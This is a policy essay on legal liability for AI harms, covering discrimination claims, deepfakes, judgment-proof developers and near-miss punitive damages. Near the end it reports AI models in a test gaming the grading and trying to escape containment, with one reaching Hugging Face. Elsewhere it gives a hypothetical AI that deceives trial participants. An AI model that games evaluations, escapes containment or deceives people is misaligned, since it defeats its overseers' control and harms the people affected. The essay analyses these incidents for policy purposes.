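Air Canada was the only defendant in Moffatt's case, but several companies often contribute to one harm. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway allowed a claim that Google had made a component of Character.AI, even though Google did not run the app, because the underlying model allegedly began at Google and was built into the app with Google's help. Goldman worries that any company supplying a model could then be strictly liable for whatever another company builds with it, and that model makers would respond by shutting out independent developers.

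That reading is probably too broad. Under the usual rule, the maker of a non-defective component is liable only if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the defective product. Garcia alleged that Google did this. A developer that only sells access to a general model, and knows little about the customer's app, would have a much better defense. Workday's case raises the opposite problem. Its customers are the employers, so the court had to treat Workday as their agent to apply the law to it.

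A user can also be the person who causes the harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, initially until May 6 (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the judge did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was a product. The order shows that a court can act quickly when a victim identifies one dangerous user, but it is much harder to hold a developer responsible for a user whom nobody has reported.

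What a company knew about a particular user is therefore valuable evidence. Meyer describes a mass shooting in British Columbia by an attacker whose messages OpenAI's staff had flagged beforehand. The company had banned the account, but the attacker returned. A jury could find the company careless without believing that every chatbot maker must predict every crime.

Companies use contracts to shift the cost of these harms. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is greater. In the Raine case, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Metz. Courts are often unwilling to enforce a liability cap against a consumer physically injured by a defective product, which is another reason it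 matters whether an AI system counts as a product.

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Suzanne Adams's family can argue that she never accepted the OpenAI terms that covered her son's conversations, and Hugging Face did not consent to OpenAI's test. Contracts between businesses, however, largely determine who bears the loss. A supplier may promise to cover its customer's legal costs, as several AI companies have done for copyright claims. More often, the customer accepts a low cap on what it can recover from the supplier. A hospital that pays an injured patient millions could get back only a year's subscription fees from the developer whose model caused the error.

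Courts can divide responsibility among several defendants, and they can refuse to enforce the most unfair contract terms. In California, for instance, a company cannot use a contract to avoid responsibility for its own fraud. But judges usually enforce even a bad bargain between two businesses. If the public wants developers to bear more of the loss, a legislature will have to make some of these terms void. It may also have to require insurance, as states do for drivers, because an injured person who wins a judgment against a startup with no money will collect very little.

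## Whether the harm can be proved

A person who has found the right defendant, with enough money to pay, can still lose for lack of evidence. This problem is much older than AI. Arnold and Musser recount that until the mid-19th century, people hurt in stagecoach crashes could sue the driver but not testify, because courts rejected witnesses with an interest in the outcome. The law covered the crash, but victims rarely sued until reformers changed this rule and several others like it.

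A refused applicant today can testify but has little to tell. Suppose Diaz, who is Hispanic, applies online for a $12,000 loan. The lender refuses within seconds, and she suspects that her ethnicity counted against her. To win a discrimination case, she would have to:

1. learn that the lender used a model;
2. obtain the model and the data;
3. show that the model is faulty or disadvantages Hispanic applicants;
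4. show that this is why the lender refused her;
5. pay the experts who do most of this work.

### What stands in Diaz's way

General law seldom requires a company to reveal that it used a model in a decision. Diaz can guess from the speed of the refusal, as Mobley did from a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., but a company could remove that clue by holding its emails until office hours. Many job applicants never hear back. Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that represents low-income people, called such models "a black box for consumers" when the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2024) published advice on how state law applies to AI.

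An American court can order the lender to hand over the model and the data, but usually only after a judge has found the complaint plausible, so Diaz needs some evidence to get the rest. The lender may object that the model is a trade secret or belongs to a vendor. Judges seldom let a company withhold important evidence for either reason, and typically order the company to show it only to the other side's lawyers and experts. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle before a lawsuit, when the company can decline to answer.

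Diaz may never reach a judge. Many lenders' terms send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid customers to combine their claims. Arbitrators usually allow less exchange of documents than courts do, and the results are mostly confidential, so applicants can rarely learn from earlier cases. Congress banned these clauses in home mortgages in 2010 but left them legal in most other consumer loans. The CFPB has also decided to stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, so lawyers have lost a public source for finding people with similar experiences.

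By the time a court orders disclosure, the lender may have retrained the model several times. Unless someone kept the version that scored Diaz's application, her expert will be testing a different one. Companies have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but few refused applicants warn them in time. Federal credit rules make lenders keep applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months, but the rules don't clearly require lenders to keep the model.

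Generative models are even harder to test, partly because evaluators can't reliably reproduce one another's results, as Selbst and his co-authors observe. An employer who asks a chatbot to rate the same résumé twice may get two different ratings, and a small change in the instructions can change both. Only the employer would have a record of those instructions, and it may not have kept one.

To prove a disparity, Diaz also needs data on other applicants' race or ethnicity, but Regulation B, the federal rule against discrimination in lending, generally forbids lenders to ask for it outside mortgage lending. Experts therefore have to estimate race or ethnicity from surnames and addresses, and the lender can dispute their estimates.

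Even a proven disparity may not explain Diaz's own refusal. Suppose the model refuses 30% of Hispanic applicants but only 20% of other applicants with equally good finances. Out of every 100 Hispanic applicants, the lender would have refused 20 anyway, so ethnicity made the difference for 10 of the 30 it refused. Diaz has a one-in-three chance of being among those 10, but she must show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the refusal rate is *p* for Hispanic applicants and *q* for the others, the disparity accounts for (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the Hispanic refusals, which exceeds one half only when *p* is more than twice *q*. American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about whether a drug or chemical caused an illness.

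Discrimination law has a partial answer. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves that an employer discriminated as a regular practice, the employer must show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting each applicant. Courts generally reserve this method for government suits and class actions, so it wouldn't help Diaz if she sued alone.

The cost of a statistician may stop her first. At $400 an hour, 150 hours of work would cost $60,000, five times the loan she wanted. Federal credit law caps punitive damages at $10,000 in an individual case, though she could also claim her actual losses. If she wins, the lender has to pay her lawyer, but probably not her statistician. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a civil rights statute awarding "a reasonable attorney's fee" did not cover expert fees. Congress responded that year by adding expert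 fees to Title VII, so a successful job applicant can recover them, but it did not make the same change to the credit statute.

### Reasons, notices and access to data

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that once a court orders disclosure, a model can be easier to examine than a person. A loan officer can't repeat last year's decision with one fact changed, but an expert can run Diaz's application through a saved model again with a different postcode. If the answer changes, Diaz has evidence about her own refusal and no longer depends on group averages. This test depends on companies keeping the model and the data, which Kleinberg and colleagues think regulation may have to require.

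Diaz has another advantage because she applied for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender cannot simply tell her that her score was too low.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained how this duty applies to complex models. If a model marked applicants down for their profession, a lender that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop. An earlier circular, from 2022, said that lenders could not use the complexity of their technology as an excuse.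 On that reading, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to turn people down if it can't find out why the model rejects them.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents that the bureau said "should not be enforced or otherwise relied upon by the Bureau" during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. However, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) points out that the bureau did not reject the guidance on its merits. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which contain no exception for complex models, and Diaz can still sue to enforce it. She has lost an official interpretation that she could have shown to a judge.

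The lender's reasons may be weak evidence. Diaz could be given an accurate reason, such as "length of employment", and still not know how the lender treated anyone else. The lender also has to choose a method to work out which factors mattered most. Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that popular methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. A lender could therefore choose the method that gives the least embarrassing explanation.

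A reason that does expose a proxy for ethnicity has also become less useful in federal court, because in April 2026 the CFPB finalized a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule. Disparate impact claims are still available under state law and the Fair Housing Act, so the change mostly affects credit cards, car loans and personal loans like the one Diaz wanted, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

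Tenants and job applicants get less information than borrowers. If a landlord or employer turns them down because of a report from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 entitles them to a notice naming the agency and, if they ask, a free copy of their file. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the act does not entitle them to a statement of reasons. The center adds that landlords often send no notice, and that many courts have held that applicants cannot sue when they don't receive one. Reed's landlord probably owed her this notice, and a two-line refusal would not satisfy the act.

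When a lender refuses a borrower over rental history, the borrower's rights also depend on how the lender got the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular on how the 1970 act applies to algorithmic scores for hiring, but it withdrew that one too. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, arguing that its candidate scores count as consumer reports under the act.

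The center wants Congress to require companies to give reasons whenever they refuse someone a home or a bank account, whatever information they used. Some banks won't explain why an automated fraud tool froze a customer's money, because the law forbids them to reveal that they reported suspicious activity. The center says the ban covers only the report, and a bank may describe the transactions that worried it. The center also wants companies to tell people when a model contributed to a refusal. That rule would need a definition of AI, but the duty to give reasons would not.

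Colorado has already chosen an AI-specific law. Bank customers will also receive the notices and access to data that the new statute would give Reed, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's newly adopted rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

Unlike American credit law, European data-protection law covers far more than loans. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant decision that a company fully automates. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the credit-scoring firm, Dun & Bradstreet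 Austria, had to explain how it had actually used her data, not just hand over a formula. If a firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. An applicant could learn a lot about her own score this way, but she could not use that information to prove a disparity, because she has no right to other people's data.

### Testing from the outside

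Outsiders can sometimes get evidence without the company's help. Civil rights groups have long sent pairs of similar testers, one Black and one white, to the same landlord. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed Black testers who received false information to sue. Researchers use a similar method with employers, sending them job applications that differ only in the name.

Software makes such tests much cheaper. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned each résumé a name that suggested a race and sex, so only chance could link a name to better qualifications. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of getting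 hired by one to three percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also varied the names on résumés, but asked models whether to interview each candidate. With simple instructions, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

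The two studies' results for Black men differ, but both could be right, since the studies used different models, instructions and questions. A court could not infer from either study how a particular employer's system treated a particular applicant. A plaintiff would need to test that system with that employer's instructions, preferably soon after the refusal, because developers may replace the model. They have already replaced most of the models in both studies.

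Small gaps are also harder to prove. If one group has a 50% chance of an interview and another has 47%, a tester needs about 2,200 applications from each group before the difference reaches the two standard deviations that many courts look for. A tester can run that many through a program in an afternoon, but a human recruiter would notice the flood of applications. Even then, no single applicant could show that she probably lost the job because of a three-point gap, although the gap could affect thousands of people if many employers used the same model.

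Changing only the name also misses much of what disparate-impact law covers. Two applications with the same long commute or the same college will get the same score even if the model's use of commutes or colleges disadvantages Black applicants. A better test varies the suspected proxy. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, asked the lender Upstart for quotes on a $30,000 loan for applicants identical except for their college. The graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more than the graduate of New York University. This inexpensive test led Upstart to agree later that year to the outside monitoring of its model, which gave access that few plaintiffs could have won in court.

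Testers usually have to invent applicants, which many websites' terms of service forbid. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that researchers who broke those terms to test job sites for discrimination would not violate the federal anti-hacking law, but a company can still block their accounts. Outsiders cannot easily test a tool that accepts applications only from a company's own customers.

### The EU changes the burden of proof

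The EU is the best test of whether legislators can fix these problems. Its 1985 product liability law made injured people prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to the consultation before the recent reform called this burden an obstacle. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), keeps the burden but makes it easier to meet. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026, and defines "product" to include software.

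Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses recommends far too much, and the patient who follows its advice ends up in the hospital. The case would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
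2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also does so if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
4. If the app's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

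The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. But if the defect came from a software update under its control, it can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. It also can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

Some of this would be less of a change in the United States, where courts already order extensive disclosure and "more likely than not" is the ordinary civil standard of proof. In many European courts, the judge must be nearly certain, and plaintiffs have few ways to obtain the other side's documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that Belgium's government, for example, has acknowledged that the new disclosure duty goes beyond its existing rules.

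The directive's effects will depend on national legislation. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into their law, and that Finland and Sweden were proposing easier tests than "excessive difficulties". Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that courts will take time to clarify the directive because it covers only newly marketed products.

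None of this would help Diaz, because the directive doesn't cover a refused loan or job. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted personal data.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. According to a Council of the European Union document, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims that someone's fault led an AI system to cause damage. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission said this would make it easier to get compensation for discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw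 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A refused applicant in Europe can still rely on discrimination law, which courts began to adapt long before AI. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered a pay system at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss that was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. The court ruled that an employer with such a system must prove that it does not discriminate. EU legislators later wrote a shared burden of proof into the discrimination directives, which apply to employers whether or not they use software. But the applicant needs some facts to start with. In 2012 the court held that Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview, had no right to know whether it had hired someone else, although a national court could count the company's silence against it.

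The free-market writers can fairly cite *Danfoss* as an example of judges adapting an old rule to an opaque system. The product liability reform supports them less. The 1985 directive had given injured people a right to compensation for nearly forty years, but legislators still had to order disclosure and settle that software is a product. They did so by amending general law, and their definition of a product mentions software but not AI.

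American legislators could do the same for people like Diaz. They could add expert fees to the credit statute, require lenders to keep each version of a scoring system for as long as they must keep the applications, and give tenants the same right to reasons that borrowers have. Each change would require a new law or regulation, though none would have to define AI.

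## Harms that fit no claim, or that a claim comes too late to prevent

Better access to evidence helps only people who have a claim to prove. Some harms fit no claim, either because no law clearly forbade the act or because each victim loses too little to sue. Others would be so large that no company could pay for them, and a judgment would come too late to matter.

### Sexual images of people who never posed for them

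In the fall of 2023, a boy at a Texas high school used AI to turn ordinary photos of his classmates into nude images, which then spread on Snapchat. One of the girls, Elliston Berry, was 14. Federal child pornography law has covered altered images of real children since 1996, so Berry had some protection. An adult woman would have found something missing from each of the obvious claims:

- Defamation requires a false statement that people take as fact, so a caption admitting that the image is fake could defeat the claim.
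- The main privacy claim covers the publication of true private facts, and the image doesn't show her real body.
- Copyright in the original photo belongs to whoever took it.
- Many state laws on revenge porn covered only real images.

Her lawyer could have tried a claim for inflicting emotional distress, and a sympathetic judge might have stretched another claim to cover her case. But the culprit in such cases was often anonymous or had no money, and Section 230 protected the sites from liability.

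Congress filled much of this gap with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, sites that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty. Nearly all states have passed their own laws against these fakes, according to Curl and Rozenshtein.

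The federal act covers fakes made with ordinary photo-editing software as well as with AI, so nobody can escape it by arguing about what counts as AI. But it punishes publishing, and doesn't ban making an image privately or selling the app that makes it. It also gives victims no right to sue. Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photos and post the results publicly. Prosecutors could charge the users, but it is less clear that xAI "knowingly" published the images. Prosecutors face the same difficulty when a model breaks into a computer.

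General law can still be useful once a specific statute exists. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that offered to undress people in photos. He sued under California's unfair competition law, which forbids any unlawful business practice, but the case relied largely on other statutes the sites had allegedly broken, including a recent one on deepfake pornography.

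This history fits Chisholm's advice to legislate only after experience reveals a harm that existing law can't reach. It also shows that following the advice can leave victims unprotected for years. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017, so victims waited more than seven years for the federal act.

Narrow statutes aimed at political media have done worse in court. Curl and Rozenshtein report that more than half of states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require disclaimers on it. Federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's versions, reasoning that they could suppress parody and satire. A fake video that mocks a governor would have far more defenders on free-speech grounds than fake nude images do.

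### Small losses to many people

A company can also cause a lot of harm without giving anyone a good reason to sue. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that this happens when harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source.

Suppose a retailer's pricing software unlawfully overcharges five million customers by $4 each. The losses total $20 million, but it makes no sense for any one customer to hire a lawyer over $4. The law has long had ways to handle this. A class action can combine the claims, unless the retailer's terms forbid it, and the FTC can treat a small injury to many people as substantial. Both approaches work because identifiable people lost money.

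Privacy is harder because few people can say what their loss was worth. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of photos copied from sites such as Facebook. Most of the people in them never found out, and those who did had lost no money. But under a 2008 Illinois statute, a company that collects someone's face data without permission owes damages of $1,000 or more for each violation, and the victim doesn't have to prove a financial loss. That gave lawyers a reason to bring a class action, which Clearview settled for about $50 million. The statute doesn't mention AI. Legislators could also set fixed damages for other small or hard-to-measure harms.

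Some AI harms are spread across the public, so no individual can sue over them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who thinks liability is the best tool for most AI problems, concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that no one could bring a tort suit over AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with an election. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a subtler harm called the liar's dividend, in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes are common. This leaves every voter slightly worse off without giving any of them a claim. An attorney general might try public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments sue over harm to a whole community. States used it against opioid companies with mixed results, and a case about false political speech would also raise First Amendment problems.

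Job losses from automation fit no claim for a different reason. The law has never treated doing someone's work more cheaply as a wrong. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives artists a claim when someone imitates their voice with AI, but an accountant whose employer replaces them with software has no similar right. If the public wants to help that accountant, it will have to use taxes and benefits rather than lawsuits.

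### When the company can't pay

In an unusual settlement, Clearview gave the victims a share of the company's future value because it didn't have $50 million to pay them. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof".

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives the standard account of why this matters. He compares making companies pay for accidents with making them follow safety rules, and finds that the choice depends on four things:

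1. **Knowledge.** Liability leaves decisions about safety to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than officials do.
2. **Ability to pay.** Liability deters less if the harm could exceed the company's assets.
3. **The chance of a lawsuit.** It also deters less if victims might never sue.
4. **Administrative costs.** Courts act only when someone brings a case, but regulators have to supervise companies that never hurt anyone.

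AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. The possibility of harm beyond their means favors rules.

Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The company could remove the risk by spending $500 million on precautions.

| | Cost to society | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | 1% of $10 billion = $100 million |
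| Precaution | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cheaper choice | Take it | Skip it |

The company can lose only what it has, so it ignores the $90 billion it could not pay. It would skip a precaution worth twice its price, even if its managers fully understood the risk and a court were certain to find the company liable.

Shavell's 1983 model states this generally. A company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize

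*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* is the chance that someone sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. Society would prefer the company to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*. The two match only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. If victims had only an even chance of suing in the example, the company's expected liability would fall to $50 million.

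The leading AI companies are worth much more than $10 billion, so on paper some of them could pay for a $100 billion accident. But most of that value reflects investors' hope of future profit, which would probably disappear along with the company's reputation after such an accident. Many smaller developers fit the example quite well.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $80 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it reduces the company's expected liability by only $50 million, so the company skips it. Under negligence, if courts consider the precaution part of reasonable care, it removes the whole $100 million of expected liability, so the company takes it.

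Liability is still useful. In Shavell's model, combining it with regulation usually works better than using either alone. A regulator who can't tell how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability then gives the dangerous ones a reason to do more than the standard requires. Regulation alone works as well only when companies have so few assets, or are so unlikely to be sued, that liability adds nothing.

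### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil wants to repair liability instead of relying mainly on regulation. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarizes the proposal as strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

Weil prefers strict liability because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. A court would similarly ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether anyone should have built the model. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, a developer could follow every established practice and still impose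 a large risk.

Nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant or destroys the courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes charging punitive damages for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In one hypothetical, an AI system running a drug trial has trouble recruiting participants and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

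American courts would resist this. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil's award is 200 times the actual harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the harm would satisfy the Constitution. In 1993 it had upheld an award more than 500 times the harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. That case gives Weil's approach some support, though the potential harm there was to the victim who sued, not to the whole public.

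The sums would also depend heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If a court accepts one expert's estimate of 0.002% instead of another's 0.2%, the award falls from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. That is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but probably not to a defendant facing a $2 billion award.

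The plan also needs enough near misses. If a company can pay at most $10 billion for each one, near misses must be at least ten times as common as catastrophes for the company to bear the full cost of a $100 billion risk, and a hundred times as common for a $1 trillion risk. The events of 2026 are encouraging in this respect, since AI systems have failed often and mostly with little damage. But the plan also requires someone to sue over these failures, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he didn't want to.

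Compulsory insurance would take effect before an accident, because a developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would require insurance for training as well. Shavell (1986) warns that insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers much more easily than whether an AI lab's tests are informative. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets even when their work is worth the risk.

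Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to build up a market that insurers have been leaving. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review its members' accidents. These companies would understand the risks they were insuring. But a mutual insurer can pay only what its members put in, so it still couldn't cover the largest harms.

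Trump administration officials Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks also favor liability, but they argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Weil is one of liability's strongest supporters, yet his October article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), calls for three changes to liability law. Judges could make some of the changes he has proposed over the years, but he wants legislators to act so that companies know the rules before they build.

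### What investors would do

Teachout thinks liability works long before a verdict. She writes for The Capitol Forum that by deterrence she means "our capital markets won't fund products that carry high liability". She is right about the timing, but that doesn't solve Shavell's problem. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so investors in the $10 billion company make the same calculation as its managers. They face a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, and many would accept that for a decent chance of doubling their money. Warning them of a catastrophe in the prospectus wouldn't change this calculation, because they would still lose at most $10 billion and the public would bear the other $90 billion.

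Investors are probably much more sensitive to harms that a company can pay for, such as a steady stream of lawsuits over a chatbot's effect on teenagers, than to harms it can't. Teachout's own historical account also supports a mix of lawsuits and regulation, since she says lawsuits forced disclosures that led to regulation, such as seat belt rules.

### Racing as unfair competition

Khan's theory about the AI race avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt first. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition" as well as unfair and deceptive practices. Khan argues that the ban on unfair methods could cover a company that does something dangerous while knowing its rivals may feel forced to follow.

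She relies on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934). Keppel sold penny candy with coins hidden in a few of the wrappers, so children who bought a piece were gambling. Candy makers who thought this was wrong lost sales to those who did it. The Supreme Court let the FTC stop the practice, although it involved neither fraud nor monopoly. In the passage that Wright reproduces, the Court objected to competition that makes rivals lose business unless they adopt a practice they are "under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

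AI companies have described their situation in a similar way. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone may fall permanently behind. The paper quotes a 2015 email to Elon Musk, sent before OpenAI existed, in which Sam Altman wrote that if AI development was "going to happen anyway," it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. If the FTC could order each leading company to stop taking the same dangerous shortcut, none would fall behind the others by obeying, and they would not need an antitrust exemption.

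But the candy case was easier. Many states already outlawed lotteries, and few people in 1934 defended teaching children to gamble. There is no similar agreement about how much testing a model needs, so the FTC would have to invent a standard and then persuade a court that companies should have known it. Keppel's honest rivals had also refused to sell candy that way, whereas nearly all the leading AI labs are racing, and each can say it is trying to keep a less careful company from winning.

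Later courts have read the law more narrowly. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont and another maker of gasoline additives because the FTC had shown neither an anticompetitive purpose nor the lack of a legitimate business reason. A lab that releases a better model has an obvious business reason. In 2024 a federal court in Texas also held that the FTC can't write general rules about unfair methods of competition, which would leave it to pursue the labs one at a time. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would have to be willing to bring those cases. He is suspicious of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions, but accusing them of racing unlawfully would go much further.

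*Keppel* could plausibly support a case against a company whose own emails show that it skipped tests it thought necessary because a rival was about to launch. Using *Keppel* to slow the whole industry is unlikely to work.

### Accidents before release

Khan's September post was about companies "creating and releasing" dangerous products. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the models in the summer's break-ins had not been released. The models were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and searched online for answers and for clues about how they would be graded. Proper containment would have made this harmless, but MacCarthy and Beier write that the researchers left the models unmonitored, with all the time and computing power they needed to keep trying to get out.

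Much of the law on dangerous products depends on a sale. Product liability applies to things a company puts on the market, and consumer-protection law mostly covers what a company tells or does to consumers. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test and had not bought a product that failed. Negligence law covers testing, just as it would cover an explosion at a factory that had not yet shipped anything, but it gives officials no right to inspect the laboratory beforehand.

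Several proposed powers would also take effect too late. Anthropic told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to block the release of risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). Such an order would not have helped with a model that escaped during a test. In October, President Trump's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately. That instruction covers testing, but Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences of disobeying.

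MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. There is a precedent in biology: in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for gene-splicing experiments that required stricter containment for more dangerous work. Laboratories that took federal money had to follow them whether or not they ever sold anything. AI companies mostly don't depend on federal research grants, so a similar system would need a statute or a condition in government contracts. It would also have to keep changing, since MacCarthy and Beier concede that a capable enough model might escape the best containment now available.

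Regulating the company is another way to cover testing. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would apply rules to large AI developers instead of to particular models or uses. American law often regulates banks and insurers this way. A bank examiner can look at how a bank manages risk without waiting for it to launch a new account. California's SB 53 does a little of this by requiring large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

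### How much depends on extreme risk

Many of the critics who started this debate, including Gebru and Bedoya, think talk of catastrophe is a distraction. Some people inside the industry disagree. MacCarthy and Beier quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. They also quote Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who thought the Hugging Face attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

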